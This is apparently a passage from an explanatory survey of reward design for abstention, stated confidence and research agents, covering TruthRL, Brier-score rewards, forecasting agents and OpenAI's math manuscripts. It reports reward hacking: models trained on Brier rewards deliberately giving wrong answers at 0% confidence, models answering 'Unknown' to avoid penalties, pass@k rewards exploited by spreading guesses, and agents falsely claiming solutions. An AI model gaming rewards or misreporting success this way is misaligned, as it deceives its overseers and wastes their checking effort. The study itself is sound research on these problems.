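Using this reward directly also makes a model learn less from rare correct answers. Suppose one of eight responses is right, five are wrong and two are abstentions. A higher reward for abstaining raises the group's average, which is the baseline for every response's credit. After the usual adjustment for the spread of the rewards, the credit for the right answer falls from 2.1 to 1.5. When Pan and colleagues tried this version, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%. TIAR avoids the problem by calculating each response's credit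 with TruthRL's rewards and then adding 1 − 2p to the credit for abstentions only.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, which includes many questions that nobody could answer properly, such as ones with false premises. Their score combines how often a model abstains when it should with how often its abstentions are justified. With Llama, TIAR beat TruthRL's fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, and average accuracy was almost the same, at 72.6% against 72.7%. This is weak evidence that TIAR helps, because the results come from a single training run and TIAR would win on at least 17 datasets more than a third of the time even if the two methods were equally good.

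### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A developer can instead train one model to follow whatever threshold the user asks for. An earlier attempt failed because the model abstained about equally often at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to how the usual training method adjusts rewards.

A right answer earns +1 whether the threshold is 50% or 90%, but a wrong answer earns −1 at 50% and −9 at 90%. The method subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight answers, four right and four wrong, this turns both sets of rewards into +1 and −1, so the larger penalty is lost before the model can learn from it.

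He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation, but then the huge penalties at high thresholds made training unstable. They solved this by starting with the full rewards and gradually shrinking them, most of all at high thresholds. By the end of training, the rewards at the 90% threshold are +0.1 for a correct answer and −0.9 for a wrong one. Dividing both by ten doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

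Two open models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, were trained on 30,000 maths and factual questions with thresholds between 0% and 90%, then tested on eight benchmarks. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy when it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The threshold therefore gave real control over the model's behaviour, although 81% is short of the 90% that the prompt asked for. When the prompt required an answer to every question, the models did about as well as ones trained with right-or-wrong rewards, so the training didn't noticeably reduce their ability.

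On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, raising a low threshold removed many wrong answers and hardly any right ones. A modest threshold can therefore keep most right answers to hard questions if a model can identify which of its attempts are likely to fail.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had less success with the same idea in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They trained Qwen3-14B with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at 65% and 85%. At a threshold of t, a right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention zero, which is the original rule multiplied by 1 − t. They also tried leaving the model unchanged and training a second version of it as a selector, which judges whether each answer is right and withholds the doubtful ones.

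| Method | TriviaQA questions answered | Share of those answers wrong | Average score on TriviaQA | Average score on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning with varying thresholds | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Filter using the original model's own confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Separate selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
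| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious but did little to make it follow the threshold stated in the prompt. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of TriviaQA questions it answered by only two percentage points. A version whose reward always used 75%, whatever the prompt said, responded to the change about as much. Results varied widely between three training runs, so Terven and colleagues consider the comparison between these versions inconclusive.

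Terven and colleagues used the small rewards that He and colleagues reached only at the end of training. When He and colleagues used those rewards from the start, their model also failed to tell thresholds apart. This may explain why the two studies got different results, though they also used different models and questions, and Terven and colleagues trained on far fewer examples.

### An incentive without self-knowledge

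Terven and colleagues point out that a penalty gives a model an incentive to abstain when it will probably be wrong, but doesn't ensure that it can judge how likely it is to be right. To follow a threshold, a model has to estimate the probability that its answer is right and then compare that estimate with the threshold, and it can fail at either step.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested both steps on 12 versions of four small open models. The prompt gave one point for a right answer, none for a wrong one, and t points for abstaining, which is equivalent to the rule in the table of penalties. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one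 percentage point.

Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they did not have to judge it themselves. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rate by only about three percentage points.

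The strongest models seem to respond more to the threshold. Moon reports that in a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining, because they still gave too many answers that were likely to be wrong.

Despite these failures, the small models had useful information about their chances of being right, which they failed to use when deciding for themselves whether to answer. Moon asked the models whether each of their answers was correct, used questions with known answers to convert their replies into realistic probabilities, and had a separate program apply the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, this system answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. At 75%, it answered 17% and got 82% of those right.

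That information didn't transfer reliably to other questions. Moon adjusted the probabilities using TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, another set of factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, the system scored worse than it would have by always abstaining. Terven and colleagues also calibrated their selector on TriviaQA. It scored below zero on NQ-Open, even though it still told right answers from wrong ones fairly well there.

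How closely He and colleagues' larger model met the requested accuracy threshold depended heavily on the subject. Averaged over thresholds from 0% to 90%, its accuracy fell short by only 0.1 percentage points when they pooled all the benchmarks, but by 21 points on AA-Omniscience and 37 points on SimpleQA Verified, both tests of obscure facts. On AA-Omniscience, the training still raised the average score to −0.015, compared with −0.198 with right-or-wrong rewards. The model became much less reckless, but a user who asked for 90% accuracy on obscure facts would not have got it.

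## Why can training for honest confidence make a model stop trying?

Developers can train a model to state a probability with each answer, instead of rewarding it for saying "I don't know", and let users decide how much confidence they need. Using a proper score as the only reward for this trains the model to give wrong answers on purpose, even though such a score seems like the natural choice.

### A perfect score for a wrong answer

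Suppose a model's answer has a probability p of being right. If the reward is minus the Brier score, a model that honestly states a confidence of p earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.21 when p is 30%. A model that writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0% earns 0, the highest possible reward, because it correctly predicted that its answer would be wrong.

A model chooses the answer whose correctness it is predicting, so it can avoid a Brier penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it. Weather forecasters can't do this because they don't control whether it rains. The incentive is the same as in a tournament that adds up Brier penalties but doesn't penalize unanswered questions, except that the developer didn't intend to let the model skip questions.

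*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small open models. One of its datasets, HotpotQA-Modified, contains questions about a set of short texts. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen 2.5 (3B) answered 28% of these questions correctly with an average confidence of 81%, for a Brier score of 0.51. After training with the negative Brier score as the reward, it got almost none right, but a developer who looked only at calibration would have missed this because its Brier score was a nearly perfect 0.0001.

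The log score had the same effect. Under either reward, none of the three models got more than 2.5% of the questions right at any level of difficulty.

### Adding a reward for being right

The usual remedy is to add a point for a correct answer:

reward = correctness − k × Brier score.

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the developer chooses k, the weight on the Brier score. The average reward is

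p − k[p(1 − p) + (c − p)²].

The last term punishes overclaiming and underclaiming. It disappears when the model states its true chance of being right, so an honest attempt earns

p − kp(1 − p).

A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence still earns 0. Near p = 0, the reward for an honest attempt rises with slope 1 − k, so k determines whether a very hard question is worth trying.

| Chance of being right | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
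|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.195 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

With k = 0, the model has a reason to try every question but no reason to report its confidence honestly. With k = 2, it should give up on any question it has less than a 50% chance of getting right. In general, when k is above 1, trying raises the model's expected reward only if p, its chance of being right, is greater than 1 − 1/k. This k is one more than the penalty t/(1 − t) that sets the same threshold t for abstaining.

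A weight of 2 can make a right answer score worse than a wrong one. At 10% confidence, a right answer scores −0.62 and a wrong one −0.02. Getting better at a hard question can also lower the reward. If practice raises the chance of success from 5% to 15%, the average reward for an honest attempt falls from −0.045 to −0.105.

Damani and colleagues (2025) introduced the version with k = 1 in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. A right answer scores 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one −c², so an honest attempt scores p² on average, which is never negative. They proved that this reward encourages both accuracy and honest confidence. Tan and colleagues credit them with first successfully using reinforcement learning to teach a model to both reason and state its confidence. Damani and colleagues also tried rewards that can favor giving up, but did not demonstrate that models trained on practical datasets gave up.

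### Which rewards are safe?

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards never make it worthwhile to give up. Suppose a right answer with confidence c earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c), and write f′ and g′ for the slopes of these functions. A reward is safe if it meets three conditions:

- f′(c)/(c − 1) equals g′(c)/c at every level of confidence, which is necessary for honest confidence to be the best report.
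- This shared value is never positive, so that greater confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one.
- At the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

If the shared value is always negative, honesty earns a strictly higher expected reward than dishonesty, and any improvement in the chance of being right raises that reward.

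The condition about the lowest confidence rules out giving up. The slope of the reward for an honest attempt is f(c) − g(c), which never decreases as confidence rises, so if it isn't negative at the lowest confidence, it isn't negative anywhere. For the reward with the Brier score, the shared value is −2k. At zero confidence, a right answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward is safe only if k is at most 1.

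No weight on the log score is safe at every confidence, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. With a weight of 1, a model earns more reward by giving up whenever its chance of success is below about 65%. A developer can fix this by setting a minimum confidence. In the experiments, the models stated confidence in whole percentages, and 0% counted as about 0.5%. A weight of about 0.19 is safe down to that level, and Qwen 2.5 trained with it was about as accurate as the same model rewarded only for correct answers.

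The k = 1 reward is also an average of the rewards from tests with every confidence threshold from 0% to 100%, with the low thresholds counting most. Tan and colleagues show that averaging rewards across thresholds always gives a safe reward. A model that states 30% confidence is in effect answering on every test with a threshold below 30% and abstaining on the others. The developer doesn't have to pick one threshold for all users.

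### What happens to hard questions when k is 2

In HotpotQA-Modified, each question originally came with ten texts, two of them relevant. Before training, Tan and colleagues removed two texts at random. A question counted as easy if it kept both relevant texts, medium if it lost one, and hard if it lost both, because the model then had to rely on what it already knew. The table shows how many questions Qwen 2.5 (3B) answered correctly.

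| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.2% | 27.3% | 12.2% |
| Correctness only (k = 0) | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (k = 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score (k = 2) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

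Training with k = 2 led the model to give 16% fewer right answers on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones than training for correctness alone. This roughly matches the theory, because the model has a 50% chance of success on few of the hard questions.

Tan and colleagues hand-picked three questions from the last step of training to show the range of the model's behaviour. The model responded to each question eight times. On the first, it named the same company every time, with a confidence of 60% or 70%. On the second, it guessed "Hog" twice, with similar confidence, and gave up the other six times. On the third, it gave up all eight times, with phrases such as "Unknown" or "Not provided" and a confidence of 0%.

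A model's overall scores can improve even as it stops trying on harder questions, so the problem is easy to miss without a breakdown by difficulty. Under k = 2, the model's overall accuracy rose slightly during training, from 27.9% to 28.6%, because it improved on easy questions while getting worse on the others. Its Brier score also improved, from 0.51 to 0.12.

Giving up can be reasonable when a question's relevant texts are missing, because some users would prefer to hear that there isn't enough information. But the model trained for correctness alone still got about a fifth of these questions right, and users who receive a stated confidence can ignore guesses they don't want.

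The effect of k = 2 varied a lot between maths datasets. On BigMath, Qwen 2.5 got 31.9% of the hard questions right, almost as many as the 32.3% it got when trained only for correctness. On DeepMath-103K, it got almost no questions right at any difficulty, compared with 42% overall when trained only for correctness.

The collapse on DeepMath-103K may have happened because the model couldn't predict well which problems it would solve. If so, it had to try all of them or none, and 42% is below the 50% needed for trying to earn more reward than giving up. Qwen 3 (4B), which did better on DeepMath-103K, kept trying under k = 2 and got 69% right. But this doesn't explain why Qwen 2.5 kept trying the hard problems in BigMath. The formula gives the point at which giving up would earn more, but a model might not discover this during training.

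### The forecaster that answered "Unknown"

Training with k = 1 seemed to make a model give up in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), even though k = 1 should be safe in theory. The paper trained a model called OpenForecaster to answer questions about the news. A typical question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model had to come up with a name and state the probability that it was right.

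The training set had about 52,000 questions, which other language models wrote from news articles. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on them with three different rewards, then compared the results on 207 questions from the *Guardian*. With the k = 1 reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its responses. They then added another point for a correct answer, so the reward became

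2 × correctness − Brier score.

Halving this gives correctness minus half the Brier score, so the change is equivalent to lowering k from 1 to 0.5. The model then said "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. It was more accurate than with k = 1, and its stated confidence scored about the same on average. Training for correctness alone gave a negative average score under the k = 1 formula, worse than answering "Unknown" to everything.

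Chandak and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration. When a model has little confidence in its answer, the k = 1 reward hardly depends on whether the answer is right. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one −0.01, a gap of 0.20. At 80% confidence, the gap is 1.60, eight times as large. With k = 0.5, the gaps are 0.60 and 1.30, so finding a right answer to a hard question raises the reward almost half as much as finding one to an easy question.

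Their training method does not rescale rewards within each group of responses to the same question, so a small gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers gives only a small push towards right answers. At a confidence of exactly 0%, k = 1 gives no push at all, because right and wrong answers both earn 0. With k = 0.5, a right answer would still earn 0.5.

Overconfidence can also make giving up the better choice under k = 1. The average reward for an attempt is c(2p − c), which is positive only if the stated confidence is less than twice the true chance of success. A model that has a 5% chance of being right but says 15% earns −0.0075 on average, so it would do better to give up. Saying 5% would earn more, but only 0.0025, so training would only weakly favour an honest attempt over "Unknown". With k = 0.5, a model with a 5% chance could say anything up to about 28% before giving up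 became the better choice.

### Was k = 1 harmless elsewhere?

In experiments by Tan and colleagues, k = 1 did little harm to Qwen 2.5's accuracy, which stayed within about two percentage points of what training for correctness alone achieved on all four datasets and at every level of difficulty. The model's confidence also became far more realistic. On HotpotQA-Modified, it was overconfident by 6 points on average, compared with 55 points after correctness training.

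The results for Qwen 3 (4B) are more concerning. The table shows them for the hard questions in HotpotQA-Modified, where another language model judged whether each response was an attempt.

| Training | Right answers | Responses that gave up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 27% |
| Correctness only (k = 0) | 21.3% | 6% |
| k = 1 | 18.9% | 25% |
| k = 2 | 13.8% | 53% |

The model already gave up on about a quarter of these questions before training. Rewarding correctness alone almost eliminated this behavior, while training with k = 1 left it nearly unchanged. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, k = 1 lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on hard questions and hardly at all on easy ones.

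This suggests a way to reconcile the two studies. A k = 1 reward may not teach a model to give up, but it does little to discourage a model that already gives up. If so, some of OpenForecaster's "Unknown" answers may come from a habit the model had before training.

The differences between the tasks also fit this explanation. Qwen3-8B initially answered about 19% of the open-ended news questions correctly, so its chance on many of them must have been tiny. Under k = 1, an attempt with an honest confidence of 5% earns 0.0025. On the hard maths problems, where Qwen 2.5 reached 30% to 40%, an attempt earns around 0.1, which is a much stronger reason to try.

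Another reward that meets all three safety conditions pays c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Under this reward, an honest attempt with a 10% chance of success earns about 0.005, half as much as under k = 1. Qwen 2.5 trained with it reached only 26% accuracy on DeepMath-103K, compared with 41% under k = 1 and 42% under correctness training. On the other datasets, this reward did almost as well as k = 1. A reward can therefore be safe in theory but provide too little incentive for training to work reliably.

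Differences between models and training methods may matter just as much. OpenForecaster could reason at length before answering, while Tan and colleagues turned extended reasoning off. They also trained for 60 to 500 steps, compared with about 1,300 in OpenForecaster's final training run. With the third model, Gemma 4 (E2B), k = 1 led to higher accuracy on hard questions than correctness training, and the model gave up only 3% of the time. Yet two other rewards that are safe in theory made it give up on over 30% of the hard questions. Because similar rewards can give such different results, a single comparison can't show how often k = 1 will cause trouble.

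The most useful experiment would train the same models on both news questions and maths problems, with weights of k = 0.5 and k = 1. Tan and colleagues tested weights of 1 and 2 but not 0.5. For now, 0.5 seems the better choice for questions a model will usually get wrong, because Chandak and colleagues found that it increased effort without making the stated confidence worse.

However, lowering k also reduces the penalty for overstating confidence. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right but says 90%. With k = 1, its average reward is −0.27, which is worse than giving up. With k = 0.5, its average reward is 0.015, which is slightly better than giving up but far below the 0.195 it would get for saying 30%.

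Tan and colleagues observed a similar drawback with a reward that punishes overconfidence less than underconfidence. Their most extreme version gives a reward of about 0.06 for an honest attempt with a 10% chance of success, six times as much as k = 1. But Qwen 2.5 ended up overconfident by 18 percentage points on BigMath, compared with 2 points under k = 1.

### Yes/no forecasts have no answer to withhold

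None of this affects a model that forecasts whether an event will happen. The model gives only a probability, and saying 0% doesn't make the event less likely. The pure Brier reward therefore works as intended here, even though it ruins training on open-ended questions. Chandak and colleagues used only the Brier score as the reward for the 2,000 yes/no Metaculus questions in OpenForecaster's final training run.

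Training models only on yes/no questions doesn't teach them to come up with answers. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes/no questions and separately on 20,000 open-ended ones, then scored both versions on open-ended questions using the k = 1 formula. Training on yes/no questions raised the average score from −0.009 to only 0.004, while training on open-ended questions raised it to 0.086. However, the model trained only on open-ended questions did not improve on Metaculus' yes/no questions. Training on a mixture of the two gave the best balance.

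Yes/no questions also give noisier feedback, because a model can often be right for bad reasons. If it says 90% after misreading an article and the event happens, it earns almost the maximum score, and training reinforces the misreading. On an open-ended question with hundreds of possible answers, faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

A model can skip the research on a yes/no question and still give an honest forecast of 50%. The Brier score rewards research, but reinforcement learning might teach a model to be calibrated without teaching it to look for information.

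### Do forecasting agents learn to search?

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two early projects that used Brier rewards to train models to forecast from information gathered before training. Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on more than 110,000 resolved Polymarket questions, and Jeen and colleagues (2026) trained one with 120 billion parameters on about 10,000 historical questions. Both projects improved their models' forecasts, but because the information was already supplied, the models could learn to interpret evidence but not to find it.

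FutureWorld includes the search in the training. Each evening, the system collects about 2,000 yes/no questions whose answers should be available the next day, and keeps 500 of them. A model searches the web and gives a probability for each event. The system saves the searches and forecasts, checks the outcomes the following evening, and updates the model using the negative Brier score as the reward. A response without a valid probability earns −1, the same as a forecast that is certain and wrong. Because the events haven't happened yet, the answers can't leak into the search results.

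The system dropped about 36% of the questions because it could not find an outcome in time. Dropping them could bias training if, for example, delayed events are both harder to resolve and less likely to happen. Han and colleagues treat the dropped questions mainly as wasted computation.

They trained three small open models for eight days, then tested each day's version on the same 500 questions, running all the tests on one day so that later versions had no advantage from more recent news. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days for all three models. The models also improved on a separate benchmark that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, and sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

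These results show that real-world outcomes can improve a forecasting agent that does its own searching. They don't show that the agent learned when to search, because the rules required at least one search for every question. The improvement could come from better queries, better use of the search results, or more realistic probabilities.

The models may also have learned to find and copy market prices, which is a problem with ForecastBench too. Han and colleagues did not block prediction markets and betting sites, which they acknowledge can give agents a substantial advantage.

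The benefit of searching is also hard to detect in any one case. FutureWorld samples four responses to each question and compares their rewards. Suppose that in two of them the model skips useful research and says 50%, while in the other two it does the research and correctly moves to 80%. If the event happens, the responses with research earn 0.21 more. If it doesn't, which happens one time in five, they earn 0.39 less, and training pushes the model away from searching. Research earns 0.09 more on average, so training should favor it over many questions, but a smaller benefit would take many more questions to show up.

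The FutureWorld reward has no penalty for searching, so an agent has no reason to stop once further searches become almost useless. A developer could subtract a small fixed penalty for each search. Reporting honest probabilities would still earn the best expected reward, because the penalty doesn't depend on the forecast. With a penalty of 0.01, the agent should search only when the expected improvement in its Brier score is more than 0.01. But if the penalty is too large, the agent will stop researching hard questions, much as a model with k = 2 stops answering them.

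A developer could test whether an agent has learned to search by making searching optional and recording how often the agent searches on questions where research helps and on questions where it doesn't. The developer could also give the trained agent's search results to the untrained model. If the untrained model's forecasts improved, the training must have taught the agent to find better evidence.

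## How should AI research agents be rewarded for attempting open problems?

An open problem has no answer key, so somebody has to check every proposed solution. A research agent, meaning an AI system that works on a task for hours with little supervision, may fail at most of the open problems it tries. If it reports that it failed, the sponsor loses little more than the cost of computing, but if it wrongly claims success, an expert may spend days finding the mistake. A reward scheme therefore has to treat attempting a problem and claiming to have solved it as separate decisions.

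### When to attempt and when to claim

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of solving each of 1,000 open problems. An attempt costs $200, a correct solution is worth $50,000 to the sponsor, and an expert charges $2,000 to check a claim. The agent can also check its own work. Its check passes every correct solution and 10% of the wrong ones.

| What the agent does | Claims to check | Cost of checking | Net benefit |
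|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts nothing | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Attempts everything, claims everything | 1,000 | $2,000,000 | −$1,200,000 |
| Attempts everything, claims what passes its own check | 118 | $236,000 | $564,000 |
| Attempts everything, claims only correct solutions | 20 | $40,000 | $760,000 |

The attempts are worth making even though 98% of them fail, because a 2% chance of $50,000 is worth $1,000. But having an expert check a claim costs $2,000, which is 4% of $50,000, so a claim is worth checking only if its chance of being right is above 4%. An attempt that has passed the agent's own check meets that threshold, with a 17% chance of being right, but an unchecked attempt does not.

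To give the agent the same threshold, the sponsor can pay $48,000 for a correct claim (the claim's value minus the cost of checking it), pay nothing for an admitted failure, and charge $2,000 for a false claim. The charge sets the threshold, as penalties for wrong answers do on tests. With no charge, the agent should claim success on every attempt, but this charge puts the threshold at 2,000/(48,000 + 2,000), or 4%. It also gives the agent a reason to check its own work, because checking avoids 882 false claims, saving it an average of $1,764 per attempt.

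A charge can also be too high. If the agent pays for its own computing, a charge above about $7,800 makes the average attempt unprofitable, and the sponsor loses solutions worth having. Charging $2,000 for every failure, admitted or not, is worse. The agent would lose $1,200 per attempt on average, and if it tried anyway, it would gain nothing by admitting failure.

All this assumes that the expert's bill is the only damage a false claim causes. If other people build on the result before anyone finds the error, the penalty should be higher.

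In *Designing Incentives for Heterogeneous Researchers*, Yoder (2022) considers a funder who doesn't know the researcher's costs, such as a government paying for a vaccine trial. Yoder proves that the funder loses nothing by paying according to results instead of methods, even though results depend so much on luck, provided the contract also pays for negative results and the researcher can't fake or hide anything. Drug companies roughly meet the second condition because US law requires them to register their trials and report what they find, but academics who can leave disappointing results unpublished don't meet it. A developer can make an AI agent's work more like a registered trial by keeping a complete log of its runs.

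### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the 372 were about 9% of the total. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed.

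The attempts were cheap. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. If the unsuccessful attempts cost about as much, total spending per problem with a result was about eleven times that, or $1,100 to $11,000.

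This calculation is possible only because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. In an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, passed on an unconfirmed rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems. If so, the success rate was 2%, and at $200 an attempt, each solution cost about $10,000 counting failures.

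A sponsor can avoid relying on such disclosures by fixing the list of problems in advance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* benchmark of open problems does this, and includes only problems for which a program can check a proposed solution. This restriction means solutions take little effort to check, but it leaves out many important questions.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

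*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer science papers, quotes OpenAI's warning in the release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The warning is honest, but it doesn't help mathematicians decide which papers to check first. An estimated probability that each paper is correct would help, if the model had been trained to state its confidence accurately.

Developers can't always supply this from their own checks. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by research mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, after expert feedback the company thought at least five of the attempts were likely to be correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be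 wrong.

### What a computer-checked proof still costs

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. None of the three withdrawn papers did. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem stated in the code is true, but a person still has to check that it matches the theorem in the paper.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. It gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample to the Lean statement.

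Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena found about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, while its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a scheme that based rewards on "a paper with Lean code" would treat this paper the same as one with a full formal proof of its main theorem.

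Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena's writer could not compile it until the company lent them a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

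Sponsors can reduce these costs by having experts write and approve the Lean statement before any agent starts work. If this cuts the cost of checking a claim from $2,000 to $20, the agent in the earlier example can claim success on all 1,000 attempts and still produce a net benefit of $780,000. Sponsors then hardly need to charge for false claims. They pay for writing the statement once per problem, however many agents try.

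### How a conference responded to cheap claims

Academic conferences have much less control over what people send them. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its organisers worried that AI had made it easy to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* sets out experimental rules for 2027. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

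A submission limit discourages weak papers only from people who reach it. If the limit is five, an author with ten AI-written papers has to leave five out. Every weak paper they submit displaces a better one, so they have a reason to find out which papers are right. The limit doesn't deter someone with two papers from submitting both, however doubtful they are. An author with many papers could also get around it by recruiting colleagues to submit some of them.

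The video makes that harder. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20 to 30 minute talk by a visible human author, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The video adds work to every submission, and AI can't remove all of it. However, the talk tests the author's understanding rather than the paper's correctness. An author could give a clear talk about a proof with a hidden sign error, or have a correct paper rejected for explaining it badly.

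STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions for 2027, twice as many as the year before and slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 that the organisers had thought reasonable to expect. If three of the 99 committee members read each paper, each member has about 50 to read, compared with 24 at the old volume. STOC might have received more submissions without the rules, so the total doesn't show whether the rules helped.

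ICLR, a machine-learning conference, limits most authors to 20 papers, and allows only one from people who have never published at a major conference in the field. A stricter limit for newcomers makes some sense because they have less of a reputation to lose from a false claim, but it stops honest beginners with two good ideas from submitting both. A gentler measure is to help authors find their own mistakes. STOC's *Experimental Program* for 2026 offered them feedback from an AI tool before the deadline.

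### Training when every attempt fails

Training methods such as TruthRL compare each attempt's reward with the group's average, so the model learns nothing when every attempt fails and earns zero.

On hard problems, every attempt in a group usually fails. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a group of eight fails completely 85% of the time, and even a group of 64 fails completely 27% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, a group of 64 fails completely 94% of the time.

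Penalizing false claims would teach the model to admit failure in these groups, much as TruthRL taught models to abstain, but it wouldn't help the model find a solution.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

One response is to reward a group of attempts if any of them succeeds. When each attempt independently has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

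1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The table shows what happens with groups of eight when the chance of success on a single attempt rises by one percentage point.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that at least one of eight succeeds | Gain from one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.9% | 6.7 points |
| 20% | 83.2% | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.06 points |

With an ordinary reward, the gain would be one point in every row. Rewarding the best of eight attempts makes progress on a hard problem worth over 100 times as much as the same progress on one the model already solves half the time. This reward also favours variety, since eight copies of the same idea are no better than one.

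In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) trained Google's open model Gemma 2 with rewards of this kind. Larger values of k let it solve more problems, and harder ones. On some difficult sets of tasks, the model stalled under ordinary training but kept learning with the new reward. Starting with a large k and reducing it during training also improved the model's success rate on single attempts. The method can't help when all the attempts fail, because the best score among them is then zero.

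A model can exploit this reward by spreading its guesses. If the answer is one of eight possible numbers, giving each number once guarantees full marks without any mathematics. Similarly, an agent asked whether a conjecture is true can argue for it in some attempts and against it in others. This does little harm when a program checks the whole proof. But if experts have to check eight claims at $2,000 each to find a good one, the developer has trained the model to produce output that is expensive to check. In that case, the reward should subtract the cost of checking.

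### Rewarding an agent for posing its own problems

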